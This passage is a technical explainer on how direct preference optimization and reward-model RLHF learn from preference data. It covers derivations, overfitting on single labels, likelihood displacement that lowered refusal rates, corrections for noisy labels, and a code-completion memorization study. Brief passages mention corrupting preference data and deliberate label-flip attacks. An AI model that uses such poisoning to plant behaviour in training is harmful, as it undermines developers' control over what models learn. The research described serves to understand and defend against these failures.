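# Direct preference optimization and reward-model reinforcement learning: what each learns from preference data

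## How the two methods learn from the same human comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reward-model reinforcement learning are two methods of training a language model on human judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Neither step uses judgements that one answer is better than another, which people can often give even when they could not write an ideal answer themselves. Reward-model reinforcement learning is the older way of using these judgements, and the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to score responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) dropped the scoring model and fitted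 the language model directly to the comparisons.

Both methods can start from the same file of human comparisons. From that file, the finished model might retain the exact wording of responses, traces of individual records, annotators' quirks, the preference the annotators meant to express, or corruption that someone planted in the data. The mathematics below gives some reason to expect the two methods to differ in what the model retains, but also some reason to expect them not to.

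### From comparisons to rewards

The data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, the one an annotator preferred (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response), with no grade or explanation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a medical question where the chosen answer is cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. The label does not show whether the annotator cared about caution or brevity, or how much weight the annotator gave to each. Only many such pairs can narrow that down, and only for the kinds of response they cover.

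To turn labels into numbers, both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards sets the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, and DPO depends on this.

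The model is a crude picture of human judgement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that people's preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities decide different comparisons. It also notes that annotators disagree, whereas the model has a single reward for everyone. Both methods inherit these faults in their standard forms.

### Training against a reward model

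The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer. Where the original layer produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the new one produces a single number for the whole response, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

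−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The loss falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model in training is now the policy, written π(y|x): a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model π_ref. The goal is to maximize

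average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over responses that the policy itself produces. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty, so a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses. Without it, training could drive the policy towards strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

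Comparison studies most often use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. PPO is built on the policy gradient. In its simplest form, described in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), this method samples a response from the policy, finds the direction to move the model's weights to make that response more likely, and multiplies that direction by the reward. PPO refines the estimate of each response's value and limits the size of each update. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two, the policy and the reference model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

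### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. Take a single prompt. Dividing the objective by beta and reversing its sign turns the maximization into a minimization of the average, over the policy's responses, of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the reference probability of each response, scaled up according to its reward. These scaled values do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution; call it π*. The quantity to minimize is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

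π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A small case makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0, and let beta be 1. Multiplying A's probability by e (about 2.718) gives 1.359, while B and C keep 0.3 and 0.2. The sum Z is 1.859, and dividing by it gives the best policy:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy | Implicit reward |
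|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.62 |

B and C lose probability to A but keep their ratio of three to two because their rewards are equal. A's share would rise to 0.88 with beta at 0.5 and would be only 0.62 with beta at 2.

The last column comes from reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms (natural ones, here and throughout) and solving for the reward gives

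r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which is beta times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. For A it is log(0.73/0.5), or about 0.38, and for B it is log(0.16/0.3), or about −0.62. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, or 0.62, so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

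For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response. Here the Bradley-Terry model helps. It uses only reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the implicit reward of the trainable policy where the reward model's score used to stand gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

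−log σ( β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) )

DPO's loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the score comes from the policy's own probabilities. Zhao describes the quantity inside the brackets as a change in odds, meaning how much more strongly the policy favors the chosen response than the reference model did. In the example, annotators who behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would choose A over B in about 73 percent of a long run of comparisons. On that run, DPO's loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, and a separate reward model's loss is lowest at the same gap.

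### One preference pair in each method

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", with the chosen response "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" and the rejected response "It depends on many factors". Under DPO, the training program looks up how probable the policy and the reference model each find the two stored sentences. It then moves the policy's weights along

β · w · [∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x)]

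where w is σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The update therefore acts on "Seven" as the opening word, on "minutes" after "Seven", and so on through the stored text, and it pushes the other way on the words of the rejected sentence.

The factor w scales the DPO update for each pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is 0.5 for every pair. It rises towards 1 for a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order, and falls to about 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected response's. Because w never reaches zero, widening this gap always lowers the loss further. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a related direct method, aims for a finite gap instead.

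DPO can make the chosen text less likely. The loss depends on the difference between the two log ratios, and training can widen that difference by lowering both probabilities, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert points to a DPO run on a small open model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin between chosen and rejected responses widened while the log probability of the chosen ones could still drift down. DPO trains directly on stored wording, but experiments are needed to tell whether it makes the model more likely to repeat that wording.

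In reward-model reinforcement learning, the egg pair is first used to train the reward model. The update changes the reward model's weights, but not the policy, so that the first sentence scores higher relative to the second. Later the policy receives this prompt or another one and produces a response, perhaps "Lower it into boiling water and wait six to seven minutes". The reward model scores that response, and subtracting the KL penalty gives the number that scales an update to the response's probability. At this stage the egg pair affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, so the update does not directly adjust the probability of "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" unless the policy happens to produce it.

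Swamy and colleagues point out that passing preference data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Sampling from the policy cannot create new human judgements either. Any loss could be a disadvantage for reward-model reinforcement learning, but it could also remove information that developers don't want, such as private details in a response or a tired annotator's mistakes. The theorem does not determine which information is lost.

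In reward-model reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the comparisons through scores, but it can still pick up the wording of the stored responses in two ways. First, it may have learned the wording during earlier fine-tuning. Where no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses and use it as the reference model. A policy that starts from this model has already been trained to reproduce the chosen text, whichever method comes next. Second, the policy can generate similar wording itself. In the standard pipeline, annotators compare responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, so the policy may well produce something close to a stored response again, and a high score would then reinforce it. An experimenter who finds stored wording in a model after reinforcement learning has to rule out the fine-tuning data as the source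 before attributing the wording to the reward model.

### Separating the reward model, the responses and the optimizer

DPO and PPO differ in several ways, any of which could explain why the resulting models behave differently, if they do. PPO needs a separate reward model, and standard DPO has none. PPO trains on-policy, on responses that the current policy has just produced, while DPO trains offline, on a fixed set. They also use different rules to update the policy from judged responses. PPO weights its updates by reward, while DPO uses a classification loss on pairs.

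Online DPO helps to separate the effects of the differences between DPO and PPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024. At each step, the program samples two responses from the current policy, a language model picks the better one, and the program applies the usual DPO loss to the new pair. This version trains no reward model and keeps the same optimizer, so of the differences between DPO and PPO, it changes only whether the responses are on-policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses the same arrangement to study which fresh pairs are worth labelling.

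*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "online DPO" for a different set-up, which generates several new responses per prompt, scores them with a separate reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Swamy and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind on summarization, with 25 samples per prompt and the same loss and settings for the offline and online versions. The online version did better. Neither version used PPO, so PPO cannot explain the result, but the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model and how much from the new responses.

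| Method | Separate reward model | Responses that update the policy | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | stored | DPO loss |
| DPO on stored responses ranked by a reward model | yes | stored | DPO loss |
| Online DPO, language model as annotator | no | fresh | DPO loss |
| Online DPO, reward model as annotator | yes | fresh | DPO loss |
| Reward-model reinforcement learning | yes | fresh | PPO or a similar method |

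*D2PO* (2024) observes that many online methods sample new responses from the policy but still take their preferences from a fixed collection. In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the ranking of the 25 new summaries comes entirely from the old pairs. A language model that annotates during training adds new judgements, but they are its own, not the original annotators'. The version of online DPO that most cleanly isolates on-policy training uses such an annotator, so it no longer learns only from the original human comparisons. This matters for any claim about what a method learns from them.

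### When the two objectives have the same solution

DPO is derived algebraically from the reinforcement learning objective, and the two methods produce the same model under strict conditions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods must use the same beta and the same reference model, and the reference model must give every response in question a probability above zero. If a response has zero probability, no finite reward can raise it and the log ratio is undefined. Training must also reach the exact optimum. The remaining conditions concern what the models can represent, and two sets of theorems treat them differently.

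Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited preference data, both methods find the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that, even when the dataset is finite and small or patchy, the two methods return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and the policy can represent the solution. That policy may still be poor if the data are poor.

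Most of these conditions are hard to meet in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that the original DPO derivation treats the reward and policy as tables, with an independent entry for every response. A neural network shares its weights across all responses and may be unable to represent the ideal policy, in which case the equality can fail. Developers also stop training well before any exact optimum, so two policies trained toward the same optimum can still differ greatly when training ends. Raheja and Pochhi note that PPO subtracts the KL penalty throughout training, while DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the policy before it gets there.

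### How developers use the methods now

DPO spread because it was easy to run. Lambert recalls that when it appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce the RLHF pipeline in the open, and that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. As of 2026, he thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He finds it most useful in recipes that mix training data from many teacher models. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, apply DPO to reasoning traces after fine-tuning, and Liquid AI's LFM2 uses a version of it before a final round of reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that most modern DPO uses preferences labelled by a strong language model, so quirks in the data often come from a model.

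Raheja and Pochhi, writing in January 2026, still call RLHF with PPO the canonical approach, but reinforcement learning no longer always involves a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final training stage that uses a variant of GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares responses within a group. In this stage, a program checks every answer for correctness. Mellum2's developers chose this to avoid training a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. The method works only where a program can check whether an answer is right. A program cannot check whether a reply is tactful or clearly explained, so developers still depend on comparisons for qualities like these.

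## One comparison labelled once: overfitting and its effect on unlabelled responses

The three-response example in the previous section assumed many comparisons, with annotators choosing A over B about 73 percent of the time. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pair of responses in a real dataset often has one label, or a few at most. Suppose instead that one annotator compares A with B once and picks A, and that nobody judges C. The reference probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

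### What the DPO loss allows

For this label, the gap between the two implicit rewards in DPO's loss is

gap = β log(π(A) / 0.5) − β log(π(B) / 0.3)

If B's probability goes to zero while A's stays above some fixed positive value, the gap widens without limit and the loss approaches zero. C's probability does not appear in the formula.

| A | B | C | Loss, beta 0.1 | Loss, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
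| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies fit the label perfectly, though one always answers A and the other almost always answers C. For any beta, the loss is lowest when B has no probability. A higher beta makes the loss flatten out earlier, so the updates shrink sooner and B loses probability more slowly.

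Fisch and colleagues prove this for whole datasets, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then reaches its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has nonzero probability, even if nearly all the probability is on responses that never appeared in the data.

That theorem describes which policies fit the data, but training may not reach the bad ones. If A, B and C had separate parameters, gradient descent from the reference model would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so the policy would move towards (1, 0, 0). It can drift towards C only if C's score is linked to the other two, as it is in a neural network through shared weights.

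Fisch and colleagues also study a toy model with shared weights, in which the probability of a response depends only on how often each word occurs in it. For example, the vocabulary might be four equally likely words (the, cat, sat, ran), and an annotator might prefer "the cat sat" to "the cat ran". Both sentences contain "the" and "cat", so DPO leaves those scores unchanged while it raises "sat" and lowers "ran". The probability of "the cat sat" first rises from 1.6 to 2.2 percent, then falls to 0.2 percent by the time the score of "sat" has risen by 3. At that point, "sat sat sat" has a probability of 75 percent. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability in this model moves towards strings made only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one, and that the chosen response loses more probability when the two are alike.

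### Why the KL penalty loses its force

No value of beta helps here, even though beta is supposed to hold the policy near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators prefer A 80 percent of the time, the model puts the reward gap at log 4, or about 1.4, which is finite, so the KL penalty can counteract it. If they prefer A every time, only an infinite gap fits. In our example, moving all the probability to A incurs a KL penalty of only 0.69 times beta, which is finite for any beta and so cannot outweigh the infinite reward gap.

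Small samples make this common. Even when the true rate of preferring A is 80 percent, three annotators will all pick A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Near-certain preferences cause a milder form of the problem, because in the Bradley-Terry model small changes in probability near 0 or 1 correspond to large changes in the reward gap. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.4 to the gap, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3.

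The same argument applies in principle to reward-model reinforcement learning, which uses the same model of preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think it avoids the problem in practice because reward models underfit. Developers regularize them, so the reward gap stays finite even when the labels are unanimous, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an observation about common practice, and the paper has no experiment that compares the two methods.

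Its experiments compare DPO with IPO on problems about as small as ours. One uses three labels to rank three actions (first over second, second over third, first over third) and trains a policy of three numbers for 18,000 steps. By the end, DPO had put all the probability on the top action at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as the penalty grew. These runs confirm the algebra, but a language model trained for a short time on many thousands of pairs may stop well before its policy becomes that extreme.

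### A finite target

IPO comes out of a more general objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider policies that maximize the average of Ψ(q) minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to another one and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Setting Ψ(q) to log(q / (1 − q)) gives the solution that DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning share under the Bradley-Terry model. This function goes to infinity as q approaches 1. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which can never exceed 1, so the penalty always has a finite opponent. For a single preference pair, the loss becomes

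( log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's loss is zero when the chosen response's implicit reward is one half above the rejected one's, and it rises if the gap grows further, so beta again determines how far the policy moves. If C keeps its probability of 0.2, IPO gives A 0.59 and B 0.21 with beta at 1. With beta at 0.1, it gives A almost 0.80 and B about 0.003.

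The drawback is that IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this exaggerates the difference between responses that are nearly as good as each other and understates it when one is far better. Fisch and colleagues found that more evidence that one response is better than another can also bring their implicit rewards closer together. If annotators prefer the second of three responses to the first, and the third to the second, IPO puts the implicit rewards of the first and third 1 apart. Adding the expected label, the third over the first, gives that pair a target of one half too, which shrinks the distance to two thirds.

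IPO doesn't determine the probability of C either. The policy (0.007, 0.003, 0.99) has the same ratio of A to B as (0.59, 0.21, 0.20), so its IPO loss is also zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, and their proof that IPO has a single solution requires data that cover every response the reference model can give. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not how far each probability is from the reference model's.

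### The same label in a reward model

Training a separate reward model does not by itself prevent overfitting. Its loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, so without regularization the gap between the scores of A and B keeps growing as long as training continues. Developers can stop training early or penalize large scores, but they can also stop DPO early. Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularize. Their argument is about practical convenience, since the single label has the same effect on both losses.

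The methods differ more over C. Suppose regularization stops the reward model at scores of 3 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. Because C has a score, its probability under the best policy is definite. With beta at 1, that policy is about (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). Reinforcement learning would not converge to (0.01, 0, 0.99), because that policy earns almost no reward and incurs a KL penalty of 1.5.

But that score is a guess. If the reward model wrongly gives C a 5, the best policy becomes about (0.25, 0.01, 0.74), and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards a response that nobody has judged. A higher beta would reduce this shift but wouldn't correct the score. The annotator's label contains no information about C, so the change in C's probability depends on how the policy's weights tie C to A and B in DPO, and on how the reward model generalizes in reward-model reinforcement learning.

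A low DPO loss doesn't even guarantee that the model ranks A above B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, look at reference models that strongly favor the rejected response. If the reference model gives A 1 percent and B 90 percent, and beta is 1, DPO's loss has already dropped from 0.69 to 0.01 by the time A and B are equally likely. The updates are then so weak that training may stall before A becomes more likely than B. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO matches reward-model reinforcement learning only when the reference model is not too wrong. Their example doesn't quite separate the methods, though. If the true reward gap is 1, the exact solution in the previous section still makes B 33 times as likely as A, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Yang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning would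 produce this policy as well.

### When training towards refusal reduces refusals

The drift towards unjudged responses also happens in real language models. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training in which the chosen responses become less likely on average even though the loss falls. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words. The paper calls it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses.

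Their first experiment is close to the A, B and C example. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model outputs one token indicating whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single preference pair, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability during training.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
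|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none noted |

In the last row the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement did no harm. The harmful cases are those where the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues saw similar results with IPO, and with models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

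The effect comes from how a language model picks a token. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the hidden embedding, the more likely the token is. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose these vectors had two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is (−1, −1). Adding this to the hidden embedding lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 3, so the margin widens as the loss requires. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 1, because the subtraction cancels the negation that the two answers share and leaves a vector that points away from negation.

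Real models have thousands of coordinates and also adjust the token vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for single tokens. The chosen token loses more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's. For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. From this analysis they derive a similarity measure for preference pairs, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The hidden embeddings are summed along each response, and the score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum.

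They tested the score on two public preference datasets by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, though chosen responses in the lowest-scoring groups gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

The refusal experiment shows how this can change a model's behavior. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and had another model judge whether each was a refusal. They preferred refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or neither was. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent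 for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 2B. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In those pairs, A and B are the refusals and C is a response that does what the user asked. The label records only which refusal was preferred, but training makes both refusals less likely and C more likely. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

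Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data. They kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which they adjusted for length because long rejected responses inflate them. Most of the removed pairs contained two responses of the same kind. Training with DPO on the remaining pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding to the loss a fine-tuning term that directly rewards the chosen text also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Filtering worked about as well with up to 15 percent of the pairs kept, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

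Discarding at least 85 percent of a dataset is acceptable when the aim is as narrow as teaching a model to refuse. For a general assistant, developers may want the model to learn from comparisons between similar answers. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. They did not train a policy with PPO, so whether a reward model would do better remains open. A reward model fitted to these pairs would get most of its labels from comparisons between two refusals and, like DPO, would have to learn the value of compliance from the few mixed pairs.

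### Labels that are wrong by accident

The annotator in our example may also have clicked the wrong button. If the mistaken label is the only one for that pair, DPO fits it as readily as a correct one and drives the probability of the better response towards zero.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model such mistakes as random flips. Each label is reversed with the same probability ε, below one half, regardless of the content of the pair. Write L(A over B) for the usual DPO loss on the recorded label, and L(B over A) for the loss on its reverse. An existing remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the two:

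(1 − ε) · L(A over B) + ε · L(B over A)

On a single label, cDPO has a finite solution. With ε at 0.1, the implicit reward gap stops at 2.2. But cDPO doesn't undo the noise. In the earlier example of many comparisons with a true reward gap of 1, flipping 10 percent of the labels makes annotators appear to choose A 68 percent of the time instead of 73. Ordinary DPO would then settle on a gap of 0.78. cDPO settles on 0.61 because mixing in the reversed labels weakens the preference a second time.

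Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead:

[ (1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips, and in the example it recovers the true gap of 1. The method is called robust DPO (rDPO).

rDPO increases the factor that scales DPO's update for each pair from w to w + ε/(1 − 2ε), so the policy moves further on every label, including the wrong ones. The method works because correct labels outnumber wrong ones and similar pairs share weights, so the correct labels offset the extra updates from the wrong ones. A single label has no others to offset it if it is wrong. The factor never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), and the loss drops without limit as B's probability goes to zero, so rDPO on its own makes the original overfitting worse. The theoretical guarantee avoids this by capping the size of the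 policy's parameters. It also shows that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many with 10 percent of labels flipped and 25 times as many with 40 percent.

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They built 10,000 training pairs, flipped each label with 40 percent probability, and applied the corrections to DPO and to the reward model used with PPO.

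| Loss used on the noisy labels | Mean reward, direct training | Mean reward, reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With clean labels, DPO and PPO both reached 0.99. IPO scored 0.82 on the noisy data, so its finite target did not help. The reward model did not protect PPO from random errors either, which counts against a simple reading of the underfitting argument. The gap between DPO and PPO is weak evidence about the methods in general, since it comes from one small model on one easy task with different training schedules. The gain from the robust loss is more convincing because it appears in both columns, but it depended on knowing the flip rate. On real dialogue data, where the rate was unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values and got the best results with 0.1. With Llama 2 7B, DPO improved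 the win rate over the starting model by 46 percent, cDPO by 39 and rDPO by 51.

A larger test from October 2026 found the same ranking of methods. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with three different shares of flipped labels and compared the results with DPO trained on clean labels, so a 50 percent win rate means matching clean-label DPO. After two epochs, DPO won 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5 percent of the comparisons as the noise increased. rDPO, which was again given the true flip rate, won 49.4, 46.6 and 40.0 percent. It recovered much of the drop in win rate at the two lower noise levels and about a third of it at the highest. cDPO did worse than plain DPO at all three levels.

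*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports an odd result suggesting that rDPO may do more than correct errors. When the experimenters flipped about 27 percent of the original labels and trained a policy with rDPO, it outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. They suspect that the added noise discourages overfitting, but they want to repeat the test on a larger dataset.

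Annotators presumably mislabel pairs more often when the two answers are close, so a correction that assumes a single flip rate would overcorrect the easy pairs and undercorrect the hard ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a flip probability for each pair. A pair with a flip probability of one half gets no weight, and above one half the update can change direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that corrections built for random errors can also fail when someone chooses which labels to flip.

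### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues propose to bring the reward model back without reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. Then they train the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards matches the gap between the reward model's scores:

( [r(A) − r(B)] − gap )²

The reward model's scores are finite, so the target is too. Unlike IPO's target, it varies from pair to pair. If the reward model scores A 3 points above B and C's probability stays at 0.2, the policy ends with probabilities of about 0.78 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.20 for C when beta is 1. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists several related methods, including REBEL, which uses the same squared loss on fresh responses.

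Training the policy only on A and B still leaves C's probability unconstrained. But a reward model can score any pair, so developers can add the pair A and C to the training data without asking an annotator to label it. Fisch and colleagues prove that with pairs covering every possible response, distillation gives exactly the policy that maximizes the reinforcement learning objective. The policy would then also reproduce any error in the reward model's score for C.

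For that reason they add a second safeguard, a KL penalty with its two arguments swapped. It averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, so it becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to a response the reference model would produce. This penalty helps even without a reward model. Adding it to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight of 0.1 moves the solution of our example to about (0.79, 0.01, 0.20), where C has exactly the same probability as under the reference model.

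Their main test used summaries and a bias they planted. A reward model trained on human labels supplied the true preferences, and they selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of them. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every distilled policy beat both DPO and IPO. The best results in that range generally came from distilling a group of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, a favorable set-up because the experimenters knew which bias to vary. The swapped penalty without distillation brought no comparable gain. On ordinary helpfulness data the benefit nearly vanished. The policy distilled from the group won 49.7 percent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 percent, while the policy distilled from a single reward model won and lost 48.2 percent each.

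These experiments concern systematic bias. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) tested random errors instead, with rDPO, cDPO and Fisch and colleagues' distillation among the baselines. It also included iterative DPO, in which a learned preference model labels new responses. As the noise grew, the preference model became less accurate. This hurt iterative DPO, which treats each of that model's choices as certain, more than it hurt the methods that kept using the stored labels. The best results came from training the policy on the preference model's probabilities, which preserve its uncertainty about each comparison.

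## A code-completion experiment on reproducing preference data

The experiments in the previous section measured how probable stored responses became but didn't test whether a finished model would write them out. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) at Google and Google DeepMind tested this in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*. They chose code completion because many developers use it and companies may collect developers' own code to improve it. On ordinary code, a direct method reproduced about twenty times as many training examples as reward-model reinforcement learning. On invented personal file paths, both methods reproduced almost none.

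### The data and the test for memorization

A code-completion model fills a gap in code. The prompt is the code before and after the gap, and the target is the missing code. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write 6,554 short Python programs for cryptographic tasks such as encrypting a message. The programs use a library that doesn't exist, so the same code is unlikely to have appeared in a model's earlier training data.

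Of these programs, 3,562 serve as ordinary code. Each has a randomly chosen line as its target and the label "good". The other 2,992 open a file. In 1,489 of them, the experimenters replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented personal paths, such as /User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX, and labelled the example "good". The remaining 1,503 kept their original paths and were labelled "bad". These labels stand in for human preferences, since no annotator compared the code.

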